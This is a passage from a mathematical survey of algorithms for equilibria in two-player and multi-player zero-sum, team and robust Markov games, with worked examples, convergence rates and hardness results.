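This factor is below 1 only if $\eta<2\tau/(\tau^2+c^2)$. For small $\tau$, $c$ is about 0.75, so the step must shrink in proportion to $\tau$ and the number of iterations grows as $1/\tau^2$. With the largest meaningful step, $\eta=1/\tau$, each player moves directly to its softmax best response. Repeating this step converges in the example at $\tau=1$, where the factor is about 0.88, but moves away from the equilibrium at $\tau=0.5$, where the factor is about 1.6.

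Regularisation is enough for convergence if the steps are small. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) proved that magnetic mirror descent, a method of this kind, converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. Their result extends to games played as a tree of moves.

### Predicting the opponent

The players could take larger steps if each responded to the opponent's next policy instead of its current one. Suppose for a moment that they can, and let $(x',y')$ be the new policies and $(x^\star,y^\star)$ the regularised equilibrium. Taking logarithms of the update and of the softmax equation, and subtracting, gives

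$$\log x'-\log x^\star=(1-\eta\tau)(\log x-\log x^\star)+\eta A(y'-y^\star)+\text{constant}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $x'-x^\star$ and summing over actions removes the constant, because the entries of $x'-x^\star$ sum to zero. We then do the same for player 2 and add the results. The payoff terms, whose rotation caused the cycling, are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the remaining terms rearrange to $D'\le(1-\eta\tau)D$.

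Nobody can see the opponent's next policy, but it can be predicted. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, do so with an ordinary update, which gives an extragradient method. Each iteration has two lines:

$$\text{predict:}\quad \bar x_k\propto x_k^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta(Ay)_k},\qquad \bar y_\ell\propto y_\ell^{1-\eta\tau}e^{-\eta(x^\top A)_\ell};$$

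$$\text{update:}\quad x_k\leftarrow\;\propto x_k^{1-\eta\tau}e^{\eta(A\bar y)_k},\qquad y_\ell\leftarrow\;\propto y_\ell^{1-\eta\tau}e^{-\eta(\bar x^\top A)_\ell}.$$

The second line starts again from the old policies $x$ and $y$ and uses the predictions only for the opponent's behaviour. The optimistic version makes its prediction from the payoffs already computed against the previous iteration's $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, so each iteration needs one new evaluation of the payoffs instead of two.

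If $M$ is the largest absolute entry of $A$, the extragradient method works with any step up to $1/(\tau+2M)$, and the optimistic one with any step up to the smaller of $1/(2\tau+2M)$ and $1/(4M)$. Neither limit shrinks to zero with $\tau$. For both methods, Cen, Wei and Chi prove that after $t$ iterations

$$D_t\le(1-\eta\tau)^t\,D_0 .$$

If both players start from uniform policies, $D_0$ is at most $\log|\mathcal A_1|+\log|\mathcal A_2|$. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $(1+M/\tau)\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations, and this number depends on the number of actions only through the logarithm of a logarithm. If the players' bonuses differ in strength, the smaller one determines the rate.

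In the example, subtracting 1.5 from every payment lowers $M$ from 3 to 1.5. It does not change the updates, because the rescaling removes any constant. With $\tau=1$, the extragradient method may then use $\eta=1/4$. Each update multiplies the old log-odds by $\tfrac34$, then adds $q-\tfrac14$ for player 1 and subtracts $p-\tfrac14$ for player 2.

Both players start with fair coins, so their log-odds are 0. The predicted log-odds are 0.25 and −0.25, so $\bar p=0.562$ and $\bar q=0.438$. The update starts again from 0 and uses these predictions. Player 1's log-odds become $0.438-0.25=0.188$ and player 2's become $0.25-0.562=-0.312$, which gives $p=0.547$ and $q=0.423$.

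| Iteration | $p$ | $q$ | Divergence $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.423 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.565 | 0.363 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.321 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.561 | 0.293 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 0.276 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 0.511 | 0.261 | 0 |

The divergence halves at each iteration, which is faster than the factor of 3/4 that the theorem guarantees. Player 1 overshoots at first because Up has a high payoff while player 2 still plays Left often, then turns back once player 2 has adjusted.

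The optimistic method also protects a player whose opponent does not use it. If the step size at iteration $t$ is $1/((t+1)\tau)$, the player's total loss over $T$ rounds of the regularised game exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight by order $\log T$. With a suitably small $\tau$, the excess in the original game is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### What the bonus costs

The regularised equilibrium is only an approximation to an equilibrium of the original game. Write $f(x,y)=x^\top Ay$ for the original payoff. For any deviations $x'$ and $y'$, inserting the bonuses and taking them out again gives

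$$f(x',y)-f(x,y')=f_\tau(x',y)-f_\tau(x,y')+\tau\big[H(x)+H(y)-H(x')-H(y')\big].$$

The largest value of the left side is the sum of the players' possible gains in the original game. The first difference on the right is at most the same sum in the regularised game, and entropy lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of actions. So regularisation adds at most

$$\tau\,\Lambda,\qquad \Lambda=\log|\mathcal A_1|+\log|\mathcal A_2| .$$

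At $\tau=1$, the example's bound is 1.39 and the true sum is 0.29. At $\tau=0.1$, the bound is 0.14 and the true sum is 0.05.

In a Markov game the bonuses add up over the steps, so a game of $H$ steps has a bias of at most $H\tau\Lambda$. If half of the permitted error goes to this bias and half to solving the regularised game inexactly, it is enough to choose

$$\tau=\frac{\epsilon}{2H\Lambda}.$$

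A discounted game has no last step. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma<1$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$ in both formulas.

### Solving the stages one after another

These methods can be applied directly to a Markov game by using them in backward induction in place of the convex programme. With rewards between 0 and 1, the entries of a stage game are at most about $H$, so the step size is of order $1/H$ and a stage takes about $H/\tau$ iterations, up to logarithms. The players can work on all states of one step in parallel, but they must finish each step before starting the one before it, so the total is about $H^2/\tau$ iterations.

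Cen, Wei and Chi treat the discounted case with a nested loop. Starting from a guess at the values, the outer loop builds a payoff table for every state from the immediate rewards and the discounted next values. The inner loop runs the extragradient or optimistic method on each table from uniform policies, and the results become the new values. If the inner loop were exact, each outer round would multiply the error in the values by $\gamma$, so about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds are enough, up to logarithms. The payoffs are at most about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a round needs about $1/((1-\gamma)\tau)$ inner iterations. The product is

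$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\tau}\log^2\frac1\epsilon ,$$

with no dependence on the number of states. Each iteration still updates every state, so the total work does grow with the size of the game. On a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per player and $\gamma=0.99$, the method converged faster the larger $\tau$ was.

### Updating policies and values together

A nested loop needs a rule for when to stop each inner run, and the players have to switch between phases together. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace it with a single loop. At every iteration, for all states and steps at once, the algorithm

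1. makes one optimistic update of both policies, with the current estimate $Q_h(s,\cdot)$ as the payoff table;
2. recomputes the table from the value estimates, $Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')$;
3. moves the value estimate a small part of the way to the regularised payoff of the current policies,

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V_h(s)+\alpha\big[\bar x^\top Q_h(s)\,\bar y+\tau H(\bar x)-\tau H(\bar y)\big].$$

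The game's payoffs contain the value estimates, so they change whenever the estimates are updated. If the estimates changed too quickly, the policies would never reach the equilibrium, and if they changed too slowly, they would take too long to become accurate. Cen, Chi and colleagues set the step size for value updates to $\alpha=\eta\tau$, which is the rate at which the policies approach the equilibrium of a fixed regularised game. An earlier single-loop method by Wei and colleagues shrinks $\alpha$ towards zero over time, which makes convergence much slower.

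In a game of $H$ steps, the method may use $\eta=1/(8H)$. The last step does not depend on later values, so its policies converge first, and the error bound for step $h$ begins to shrink only after about $(H-h)\frac{1}{\eta\tau}\log H$ iterations. Since $\eta$ is of order $1/H$, the total is $H^2/\tau$ iterations up to logarithmic factors, which becomes $H^3/\epsilon$ when $\tau=\epsilon/(2H\Lambda)$. In the discounted case, the proof requires a step size inversely proportional to the number of states.

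The table gives iteration counts up to constants and logarithms of the game's size. The counts for the regularised equilibrium are for a fixed $\tau$, and the last column uses the $\tau$ needed for an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

| Method | Regularised equilibrium | Original game |
|---|---|---|
| Nested loop, discounted | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\tau}\log^2\frac1\epsilon$ | $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon}$ |
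| Single loop, discounted | $\frac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^4\tau}\log\frac1\epsilon$ | $\frac{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon}$ |
| Single loop, $H$ steps | $\frac{H^2}{\tau}\log\frac1\epsilon$ | $\frac{H^3}{\epsilon}$ |

The single loop is therefore only as fast as backward induction in games with $H$ steps, and its bound in discounted games is worse than that of the nested loop. Its advantage is that both players follow one fixed rule and their current policies converge, so they need no separate learning phase and no averaging over past policies.

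Step 3 of the single loop uses both players' entropies, so each player has to tell the other the entropy of its policy at every state. This isn't necessary in a single matrix game.

All these bounds are polynomial but can be large. Suppose a game has ten steps and ten actions per player, and the players want $\epsilon=0.1$ with rewards between 0 and 1. Then $\tau\approx0.0011$ and $\eta=1/80$, and the single loop's guarantee for the first step starts to improve only after about 1.5 million iterations. For games with known payoffs and tables of this size, backward induction is better because it finds an exact solution with one small linear programme for each state and step.

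### Plain gradient steps

The multiplicative updates need the payoff of every action at every state. Multi-agent learning in practice often uses a simpler method, gradient descent ascent. Each player stores a table of numbers, turns it into a policy by softmax, and takes gradient steps on the value of the whole game. In a Markov game, this value isn't concave in player 1's policy, because changing the policy at one state also changes how often play reaches other states. Standard results for convex problems therefore don't apply.

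Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, show that the entropy bonus supplies a substitute. While one player's policy is fixed, the squared length of the other's gradient is at least a constant times

$$\tau\,\big(\text{smallest action probability}\big)^2\times\big(\text{distance from the best payoff}\big).$$

A player can therefore get stuck away from its best response only if some probability goes to zero. Player 2 takes much larger steps than player 1, so it stays close to its best response while player 1 moves. The ratio of player 1's step size to player 2's must be of order $\tau^2$. The slower player's error is multiplied by about $1-\alpha\tau$ per iteration, where $\alpha$ is now its step size, so a fixed $\tau$ requires about $1/\tau^3$ iterations.

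Zeng and colleagues' proof works only if the players start close enough to the regularised equilibrium, which is easier when $\tau$ is large. They therefore begin with a large $\tau$ and reduce it. Cutting $\tau$ by a constant factor after each run of updates reaches an error of $\epsilon$ in about $\epsilon^{-3}$ updates, as does shrinking it in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$ at every iteration $k$. One of their lemmas bounds the change in the game's value by $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, wrongly omitting the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound fails in a game with one state, no rewards and a choice for player 1 alone, where the entropy bonuses add up to $\tau\log|\mathcal A_1|/(1-\gamma)$. A later inequality in the same lemma includes the factor, and the omission doesn't change the exponent of $\epsilon$.

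A stronger assumption is that every action's probability in the regularised equilibria stays above some positive constant for all $\tau$. This excludes most games of interest, because it rules out any game in which the probability of a bad action should vanish as $\tau$ goes to zero. On a game with two states and two actions per player that satisfies the assumption, the policies oscillated at first and converged smoothly after 10,000 iterations, while without a bonus they never settled. The method also converged on a second game, whose equilibrium uses one action for certain, which suggests that it doesn't need the assumption.

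### When the players see only their own payoffs

The rates so far assume that the players know the rewards and transitions. In this setting, the $1/\epsilon$ dependence from 2022 is still the reference point. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) uses it as the two-player benchmark when extending single-loop updates to larger groups. For single matrix games, *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) improves on this dependence with a different kind of algorithm.

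Learning is slower when neither player knows the game, each sees only the current state and their own action and payoff, and they play a single continuous run. Each player estimates an action's value by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of having chosen that action. This estimate is correct on average but can be very large when the action is rarely chosen.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses the log barrier, $-\sum_k\log x_k$, as its regulariser. The log barrier rises without limit as any probability approaches zero, and its steep curvature there keeps a single large estimate from moving the policy far. The algorithm estimates the value of current play with a fast running average. It changes the value estimates that define the stage games only by small capped amounts, and only after visiting every state at least once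 since the last change. It also reduces the strength of the regulariser more slowly whenever the value estimates lag behind.

The sum of the players' possible gains after $t$ rounds is then at most of order

$$\frac{(|\mathcal A_1|+|\mathcal A_2|)\,(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\;t^{1/4}},$$

up to logarithms, with high probability at all rounds at once. Here $L$ bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever stationary policies the players use. The best earlier rate for the same setting, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, was $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any fixed $\nu>0$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, where it used to take more than 500 times as many.

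The rate equals the one that Fiegel and colleagues obtained in 2026 for single matrix games, so learning the values as well does not worsen the dependence on $t$. However, solving the bound for $t$ gives a number of rounds proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-9}$, which is a factor of a billion when $\gamma=0.9$. The assumption on $L$ also excludes games in which a player can keep play away from some state, such as a pursuit game in which the pursuer can hold the evader in one corner.

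### Bonuses that depend on long-run behaviour

An entropy bonus at each state rewards a player for choosing unpredictably there. Other aims concern the whole course of play, such as exploring all of a building, imitating a demonstrator's habits or spending little time in dangerous places. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024) model these aims in *Convex Markov Games* with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a player spends in each state taking each action. In a convex Markov game, each player's utility is a concave function of its own occupancy measure. An ordinary Markov game is the special case in which the function is linear.

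The entropy of the occupancy measure illustrates the difference. It equals the entropy of the distribution of visited states plus the policy's entropy at each state, averaged over that distribution. The second term is the familiar entropy bonus. The first cannot be written as a per-step reward, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the player visits it at other times.

Backward induction fails when the best action in one state depends on the policy in another state that the same run never visits. Suppose a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability and then moves to room 3 or room 4, where it stays. Its utility is the entropy of the share of time it spends in each room, averaged over runs. If it always goes from room 1 to room 3, it should go from room 2 to room 4, and if it always goes from room 1 to room 4, it should go from room 2 to room 3. A value attached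 to room 2 alone therefore can't determine the best move there, because that move depends on the policy in room 1.

Equilibria still exist in which each player uses a single policy rather than randomising over several. The usual proof fails because a mixture of two best-response policies need not be a best response. Gemp and colleagues instead show that the set of best responses can be shrunk continuously to a point, which is enough to apply a more general fixed-point theorem. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives a new existence proof for a broader class of utilities.

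Adding $\tau$ times the entropy of the occupancy measure increases player $i$'s possible gain by at most $\tau\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A_i|)$. This bound does not depend on the length of the game, because occupancy shares sum to 1. Gemp and colleagues search for equilibria by gradient descent on a bound on the possible gains while lowering $\tau$. The method worked well in their experiments, but it has no convergence guarantee, and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard with general-sum payoffs.

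*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithms that provably reach an equilibrium in polynomial time when two players have opposed utilities. A player's utility isn't concave in the policy, but it is concave in the occupancy. When the opponent's policy is fixed and play can start in any state, one can convert smoothly between policy and occupancy. A locally optimal policy is therefore globally optimal, which is the property gradient methods need.

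The remaining problem is that a player may have many best responses and jump between them. Kalogiannis and colleagues subtract $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert_2^2$ from the maximising player's utility, where $\lambda$ is that player's occupancy measure and $\mu$ is of order $\epsilon$. The best response is then unique and changes smoothly with the opponent's policy, so the minimising player can run gradient descent on its loss against that best response, which is a smooth function of its own policy.

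In one version of the algorithm, the maximising player takes many gradient steps for each step of its opponent, and the number of iterations is of order $\epsilon^{-11/2}$. In a simpler version, the players alternate single steps of different sizes, and the number of iterations is of order $\epsilon^{-6}$. Both bounds are polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the inverse of the smallest starting probability of any state. If the utilities are already strongly concave in occupancy, the number of iterations falls to order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but each iteration uses a batch of sampled plays that grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

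These equilibria are weaker than the Markov-perfect ones that backward induction finds. Because the utility is defined over the whole run, the equilibrium condition requires only that no player can gain by deviating as measured from the starting distribution, not from each state. The theoretical exponents are also far from those for ordinary regularised games, where the dependence on the error is $1/\epsilon$. In a test on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, where the state was the previous pair of moves, the players' possible gains from deviating fell quickly to a small positive level that depended on $\mu$. A larger $\mu$ made convergence faster but increased the final error, as a larger $\tau$ does in the entropy-regularised game.

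## More than two players: separable interactions, common goals and correlated play

The fast methods for zero-sum games require exactly two players. Any two-player game with payoff tables $A$ and $B$ becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player with a single action who receives $-(A_{k\ell}+B_{k\ell})$ in each cell. The first two players keep the same actions and payoffs, so finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of a general two-player game, which is PPAD-hard even without uncertainty. Fast methods for games with more than two players therefore need further structure.

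### Payoffs that come from pairs

In a polymatrix game the players are the nodes of a network, and each linked pair plays its own two-player game. A player uses one action in all of its games and receives the sum of the results:

$$u_i(a)=\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i} r_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

The game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all players add up to zero at every joint action, though the payoffs within a single pair need not. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) gives the example of attackers who choose which internet addresses to attack while each user chooses an address to occupy. Each user plays a separate game with the attackers. The bystander above fits this form only if $A+B$ is a row term plus a column term, because its payoff would have to be the sum of two amounts, each depending on the action of one of the other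 players.

Zero-sum polymatrix games are easy because of a fact about coarse correlated equilibria. Let a mediator draw a joint action from a distribution $\sigma$ and tell each player its part. The distribution is an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by committing to a fixed action before hearing its recommendation. Write $x_i$ for the marginal of player $i$, the probabilities with which $\sigma$ recommends each of its actions. If player $i$ commits to action $b$, it expects

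$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})\big]=\sum_j\sum_{a_j}x_j(a_j)\,r_{ij}(b,a_j)=u_i(b,x_{-i}).$$

Each term involves only one opponent, so the correlation between opponents has no effect. The equilibrium condition is therefore $u_i(\sigma)\ge\max_b u_i(b,x_{-i})-\epsilon$. Adding it up over all $N$ players makes the left side zero, which leaves

$$\sum_i\max_b u_i(b,x_{-i})\le N\epsilon .$$

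If the players randomise independently, each with its own marginal, their payoffs again sum to zero, so the left side is the sum of what each could gain by deviating. No gain is negative, so no player can gain more than $N\epsilon$, and the marginals form an $N\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. Cai, Candogan, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou published this result, that the marginals of a correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium in these games, in 2016.

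For example, suppose player 1 wins 1 from each of players 2 and 3 whose coin matches its own and loses 1 to each whose coin differs. A mediator could toss a fair coin for player 1 and another for player 2, and always give player 3 the opposite of player 2's result. Nobody gains by ignoring the mediator. Each player's marginal strategy is a fair coin toss, and tossing the three coins independently is also an equilibrium.

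The proof also gives a linear programme that needs no mediator. It minimises $\sum_i w_i$ over policies $x$ and numbers $w_i$, subject to $w_i\ge u_i(b,x_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and action $b$. The minimum is zero, and every solution is a Nash equilibrium. The programme uses only the payoff tables for pairs of players, so its size doesn't grow with the number of joint actions. Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria may give a player different payoffs.

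### One controller per state

With several stages, a deviation can also change which state comes next. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, proved that the collapse still holds if a single player controls the transitions in each state, possibly a different player in different states. Park and colleagues allow the controller to be drawn at random in each state, with probabilities that do not depend on the actions. In both cases, the next-state probabilities are a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action.

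A deviating player then faces rewards and transitions that depend only on the others' marginals, so at every state and step its best-response value is the same against the correlated policy as against the independent marginals. The rest of the one-stage proof holds with values in place of payoffs and gives the same error, $N\epsilon$, which is smaller than the $(N+1)H\epsilon$ stated by Park and colleagues. The correlated policy has to be Markov, because if recommendations depend on the history of play, the marginals at a state no longer describe what a deviating player faces.

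Kalogiannis and Panageas also showed that two controllers in one state are enough to break the collapse. In a simplified version of their example, players 1 and 2 each choose Go or Wait, and player 3 pays 1 to each who chooses Go. If both choose Go, play moves to a state where each of them pays 10 to player 3. Otherwise nothing more happens. A mediator who tells one of them to go and the other to wait, chosen by a fair coin, gives each an expected 1/2. Ignoring the mediator yields 0 for always waiting and −4 for always going. The marginals are fair coins, and if the players toss them independently each expects −2 and would rather wait. (The published example has the transitions from its first state reversed relative to its own calculations, and its correlated policy is an equilibrium only from the start of the game.)

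Earlier work left open whether games with two controllers might have a fast algorithm of some other kind. No such algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD has one. Take any two-player game $(A,B)$ with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1/2. After row $k$ and column $\ell$, let play move with probability $A_{k\ell}$ to a state where player 3 pays 1 to player 1, with probability $B_{k\ell}$ to a state where player 3 pays 1 to player 2, and otherwise to a state without payments. Every payment is from one player to another, so the payoffs sum to zero, yet players 1 and 2 are playing the game $(A,B)$.

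### Algorithms, and what uncertainty changes

When each state has one controller, either fixed or drawn at random, Park and colleagues use backward induction and solve a polymatrix game at each state and step. The linear programme above could solve these games, but they focus on iterative methods that the players can run themselves. The table gives the number of iterations each kind of method needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$, up to logarithms and factors polynomial in the size of the game.

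| Method | Iterations | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Any no-regret learning | $1/\epsilon^2$ | marginals of average play |
| Optimistic learning | $1/\epsilon$ | marginals of average play |
| Entropy bonus and optimistic updates | $1/\epsilon$ | the current policies |
| Entropy bonus, fixed strength | $1/\epsilon^4$ | the current policies |
| Entropy bonus, shrinking strength | $1/\epsilon^6$ | the current policies |

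No-regret learning means that a player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. When all players learn this way, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In zero-sum games with separable interactions, the equilibrium collapse then implies that the players' marginal strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Park and colleagues use the entropy bonus only within each stage and leave it out of the payoffs they pass back to earlier stages. This avoids the difficulty described in an earlier section, where bonuses in later stages gave two opponents a common interest.

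There appears to be no published work on robust polymatrix Markov games as of December 2026. Under uniform contamination the robust game has the equilibria of a nominal one for any number of players, so the results above apply directly. For uncertain rewards and known transitions, the earlier argument about splitting extends as well. Suppose that player $i$'s penalty is a term $\Omega_i$ in its own policy plus a term in the others' policies. This happens when each player allows for errors in the rewards of its own actions and these errors can differ freely between the joint actions of the others. Write $g_i(x_i)$ for the part of player $i$'s expected later payoff that depends on its own action. The players' possible gains in a stage then sum to

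$$\sum_i\Big\{\max_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',x_{-i})+g_i(x_i')-\Omega_i(x_i')\big]-g_i(x_i)+\Omega_i(x_i)\Big\}.$$

The current payoffs $u_i(x)$ cancel because they sum to zero. The remaining expression is convex in the policies, since $u_i(x_i',x_{-i})$ is linear in $x_{-i}$ when payoffs are pairwise and $g_i$ is linear. Solving one convex programme per state and step therefore gives a robust Markov-perfect equilibrium. The later payoffs need not sum to zero, because a player can ignore the parts that other players control.

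The closest published result concerns the stricter kind of equilibrium that He and Parker use, which must hold under every model in the set. Guo, Curmei and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, treat one-stage polymatrix games that are zero-sum under every payoff table in the set. For a set with few corners, they repeat the linear programme's constraints for each corner and minimise the total. The programme has a solution even when no such equilibrium exists, so one must check that its minimum is zero. The theorem as stated omits this condition.

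### One common goal

Players who all receive the same payoff can treat the game as one decision problem over joint actions. Huang, Cao and Wang (2021) do this with uncertain transitions in *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games*. All players share one $(s,a)$-rectangular set of transition models and maximise the worst-case value of a joint policy. An optimal joint policy is a robust Markov-perfect equilibrium, because a deviation by one player yields another joint policy, which cannot have a higher worst-case value.

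In a game with a last step, backward induction computes the worst-case value of each joint action and picks the joint action with the highest worst-case value. The choice is deterministic, so each player can carry out its part alone. At each state, the algorithm must scan the joint action table, which is trivial for two players but infeasible for ten players with ten actions each.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) contains an algorithm that avoids the table by approximating the team's robust value as a sum of one term per agent. Each agent then maximises its own term. However, a sum cannot represent a task in which the agents must match each other's actions.

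The players have to share the uncertainty set as well as the payoff. Suppose every nominal reward is 0, but player 1 fears a reward as low as $A_{k\ell}\le0$ and player 2 fears one as low as $B_{k\ell}\le0$. Their worst-case payoff tables are then $A$ and $B$, so any two-player game can arise and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

With $s$-rectangular sets the single decision problem fails for a different reason. The best joint policy may require randomness that the players cannot produce on their own. Suppose two players receive 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, and the absolute errors in the four rewards sum to at most 1. Nature puts the whole error on the most likely joint action. If the players always choose the first action, their worst-case payoff is 0. If they use a shared fair coin to pick one of the two matching pairs, it is 1/2. Without a shared coin, the best they can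 do is each toss their own fair coin, which gives 1/4.

Finding the best independent policies is then a non-concave problem, but an equilibrium is still easy to find to a fixed accuracy. Players can take turns improving the common robust payoff while the others keep their policies fixed, and each finds its improvement by solving a convex programme. If a stage's payoffs span a range $R$, at most $R/\epsilon$ improvements of size $\epsilon$ or more are possible. When no such improvement remains, the policies are an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of that stage. All players have the same robust value at every state, so backward induction can continue.

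Having players take turns updating their strategies also works in potential games, where a single function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as the deviating player's payoff. If the uncertainty splits, a one-stage robust potential game is again a potential game, with potential $\Phi-\sum_i\Omega_i$. Robust versions of potential games with several states seem not to have been studied.

### Teams with opponents

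A robust game with a common goal and linked errors can also be seen as a team playing against nature. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies the general form of this problem, in which several players share a payoff but cannot coordinate their random choices, and face one adversary who gains what the team loses. For discounted games, its algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, the sum of the players' action counts, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\epsilon$.

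In each round of their algorithm, every team member takes a small gradient step on the team's payoff without consulting the others, and the adversary then plays a best response to the new team policy. The team's policy eventually settles near a point where no small change by the team's members helps against a best-responding adversary.

The adversary's last best response is usually not its equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors, every action is a best response to an even mixture, but only the even mixture gives the opponent no reason to deviate. A final linear programme therefore computes a policy for the adversary that makes the pair of policies an approximate equilibrium.

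If the uncertainty set at each state has a short list of corners, nature can replace the adversary and choose among them. An equilibrium against nature is a robust equilibrium for the team, because a member who cannot gain by deviating while nature's choice is fixed also cannot gain when nature responds with a worse one. The method therefore covers $s$-rectangular sets of this kind in discounted games with a common goal.

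The positive results for teams stop at one adversary. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, even though the game has only two opposed payoffs. A second theorem gives the same result for two teams whose payoffs are sums over pairs, with no fixed number of players. The abstract merges these two theorems.

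The proof starts from two PPAD-hard problems, a circuit puzzle and a linear variational inequality. The second problem is to find a point in a cube where a force that varies linearly with position cannot push the point any further within the cube. The proof encodes both problems in a function that one side minimises and the other maximises. This function at first contains products of three players' choices. The proof replaces these with products of two players' choices, and finally assigns all of each side's variables to two players.

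The pairwise version does not contradict the collapse of correlated equilibria, because it is not a polymatrix game of the easy kind. In those games, each player's payoff comes only from pairs it belongs to, and the players' payoffs sum to zero. Members of a team also receive payoffs from pairs they do not belong to. Removing these payoffs does not affect their decisions, but a pair inside the first team then contributes the same amount to both of its members, so the sum is no longer zero.

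Both theorems hold when the allowed error $\epsilon$ shrinks as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. They therefore rule out an algorithm that is polynomial in both the size and $1/\epsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. It remains open whether the problem is hard for teams of bounded size at a fixed error such as 0.01. Against a single adversary, hardness is known only for exponentially small errors, and the known result is CLS-hardness, where CLS is a class contained in PPAD. This is consistent with the algorithm for that case, whose running time grows with $1/\epsilon$.

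### Correlated play under uncertainty

Without such structure, one can look for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a robust Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator recommends a joint action drawn from a distribution $\mu$ at each state and step, and no player can raise its robust payoff by ignoring the recommendations and choosing its own actions.

Under $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty, each player's worst case is a number $Q_i(a)$ for each joint action, computed from the player's own robust values at the next step. The robust payoff $\sum_a\mu(a)\,Q_i(a)$ is linear in $\mu$, and so are the equilibrium conditions:

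$$\sum_a\mu(a)\big[Q_i(b,a_{-i})-Q_i(a)\big]\le 0\quad\text{for every player }i\text{ and action }b .$$

These conditions and the requirement that $\mu$ is a probability distribution form one linear programme per state and step. Each programme always has a solution, because a Nash equilibrium of the stage game satisfies the conditions. The programme can also include an objective, such as maximising the total payoff. There are only $\sum_i|\mathcal A_i|$ conditions, but $\mu$ has an entry for every joint action.

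In the battle-of-the-sexes game with uncertain payments, a fair public coin that chooses between the top-left and bottom-right cells satisfies the conditions. Each player has a robust payoff of −1/2, while committing to a single row or column would give at most −1. If the players instead toss separate coins with the same marginals, each can gain 1/4 by deviating. So under uncertainty, the marginals of a correlated solution need not form a Nash equilibrium, even in two-player zero-sum games, and the linear programme does not avoid the hardness of computing Nash equilibria.

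To play a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players need a trusted mediator or a shared random signal, and a player who has heard its recommendation may prefer not to follow it. A correlated equilibrium rules out the second problem by requiring that no player wants to replace any recommended action with another. These $\sum_i|\mathcal A_i|^2$ conditions are also linear.

The linear programme fails for $s$-rectangular sets. Each robust payoff is then a minimum of linear functions of $\mu$, and a condition comparing two such minima need not define a convex set. A deviating player may also do better with a random mixture than with any fixed action, so there are infinitely many deviations to check.

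### How much data the equilibria need

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why learners might want robust equilibria. In its example, a fisherman plays against an officer in two cities whose models differ in one parameter, 0.049 against 0.051. The equilibrium computed for one city ends with no punishments, while the equilibrium computed for the other ends with a revoked licence. The robust equilibrium is nearly the same in both cities.

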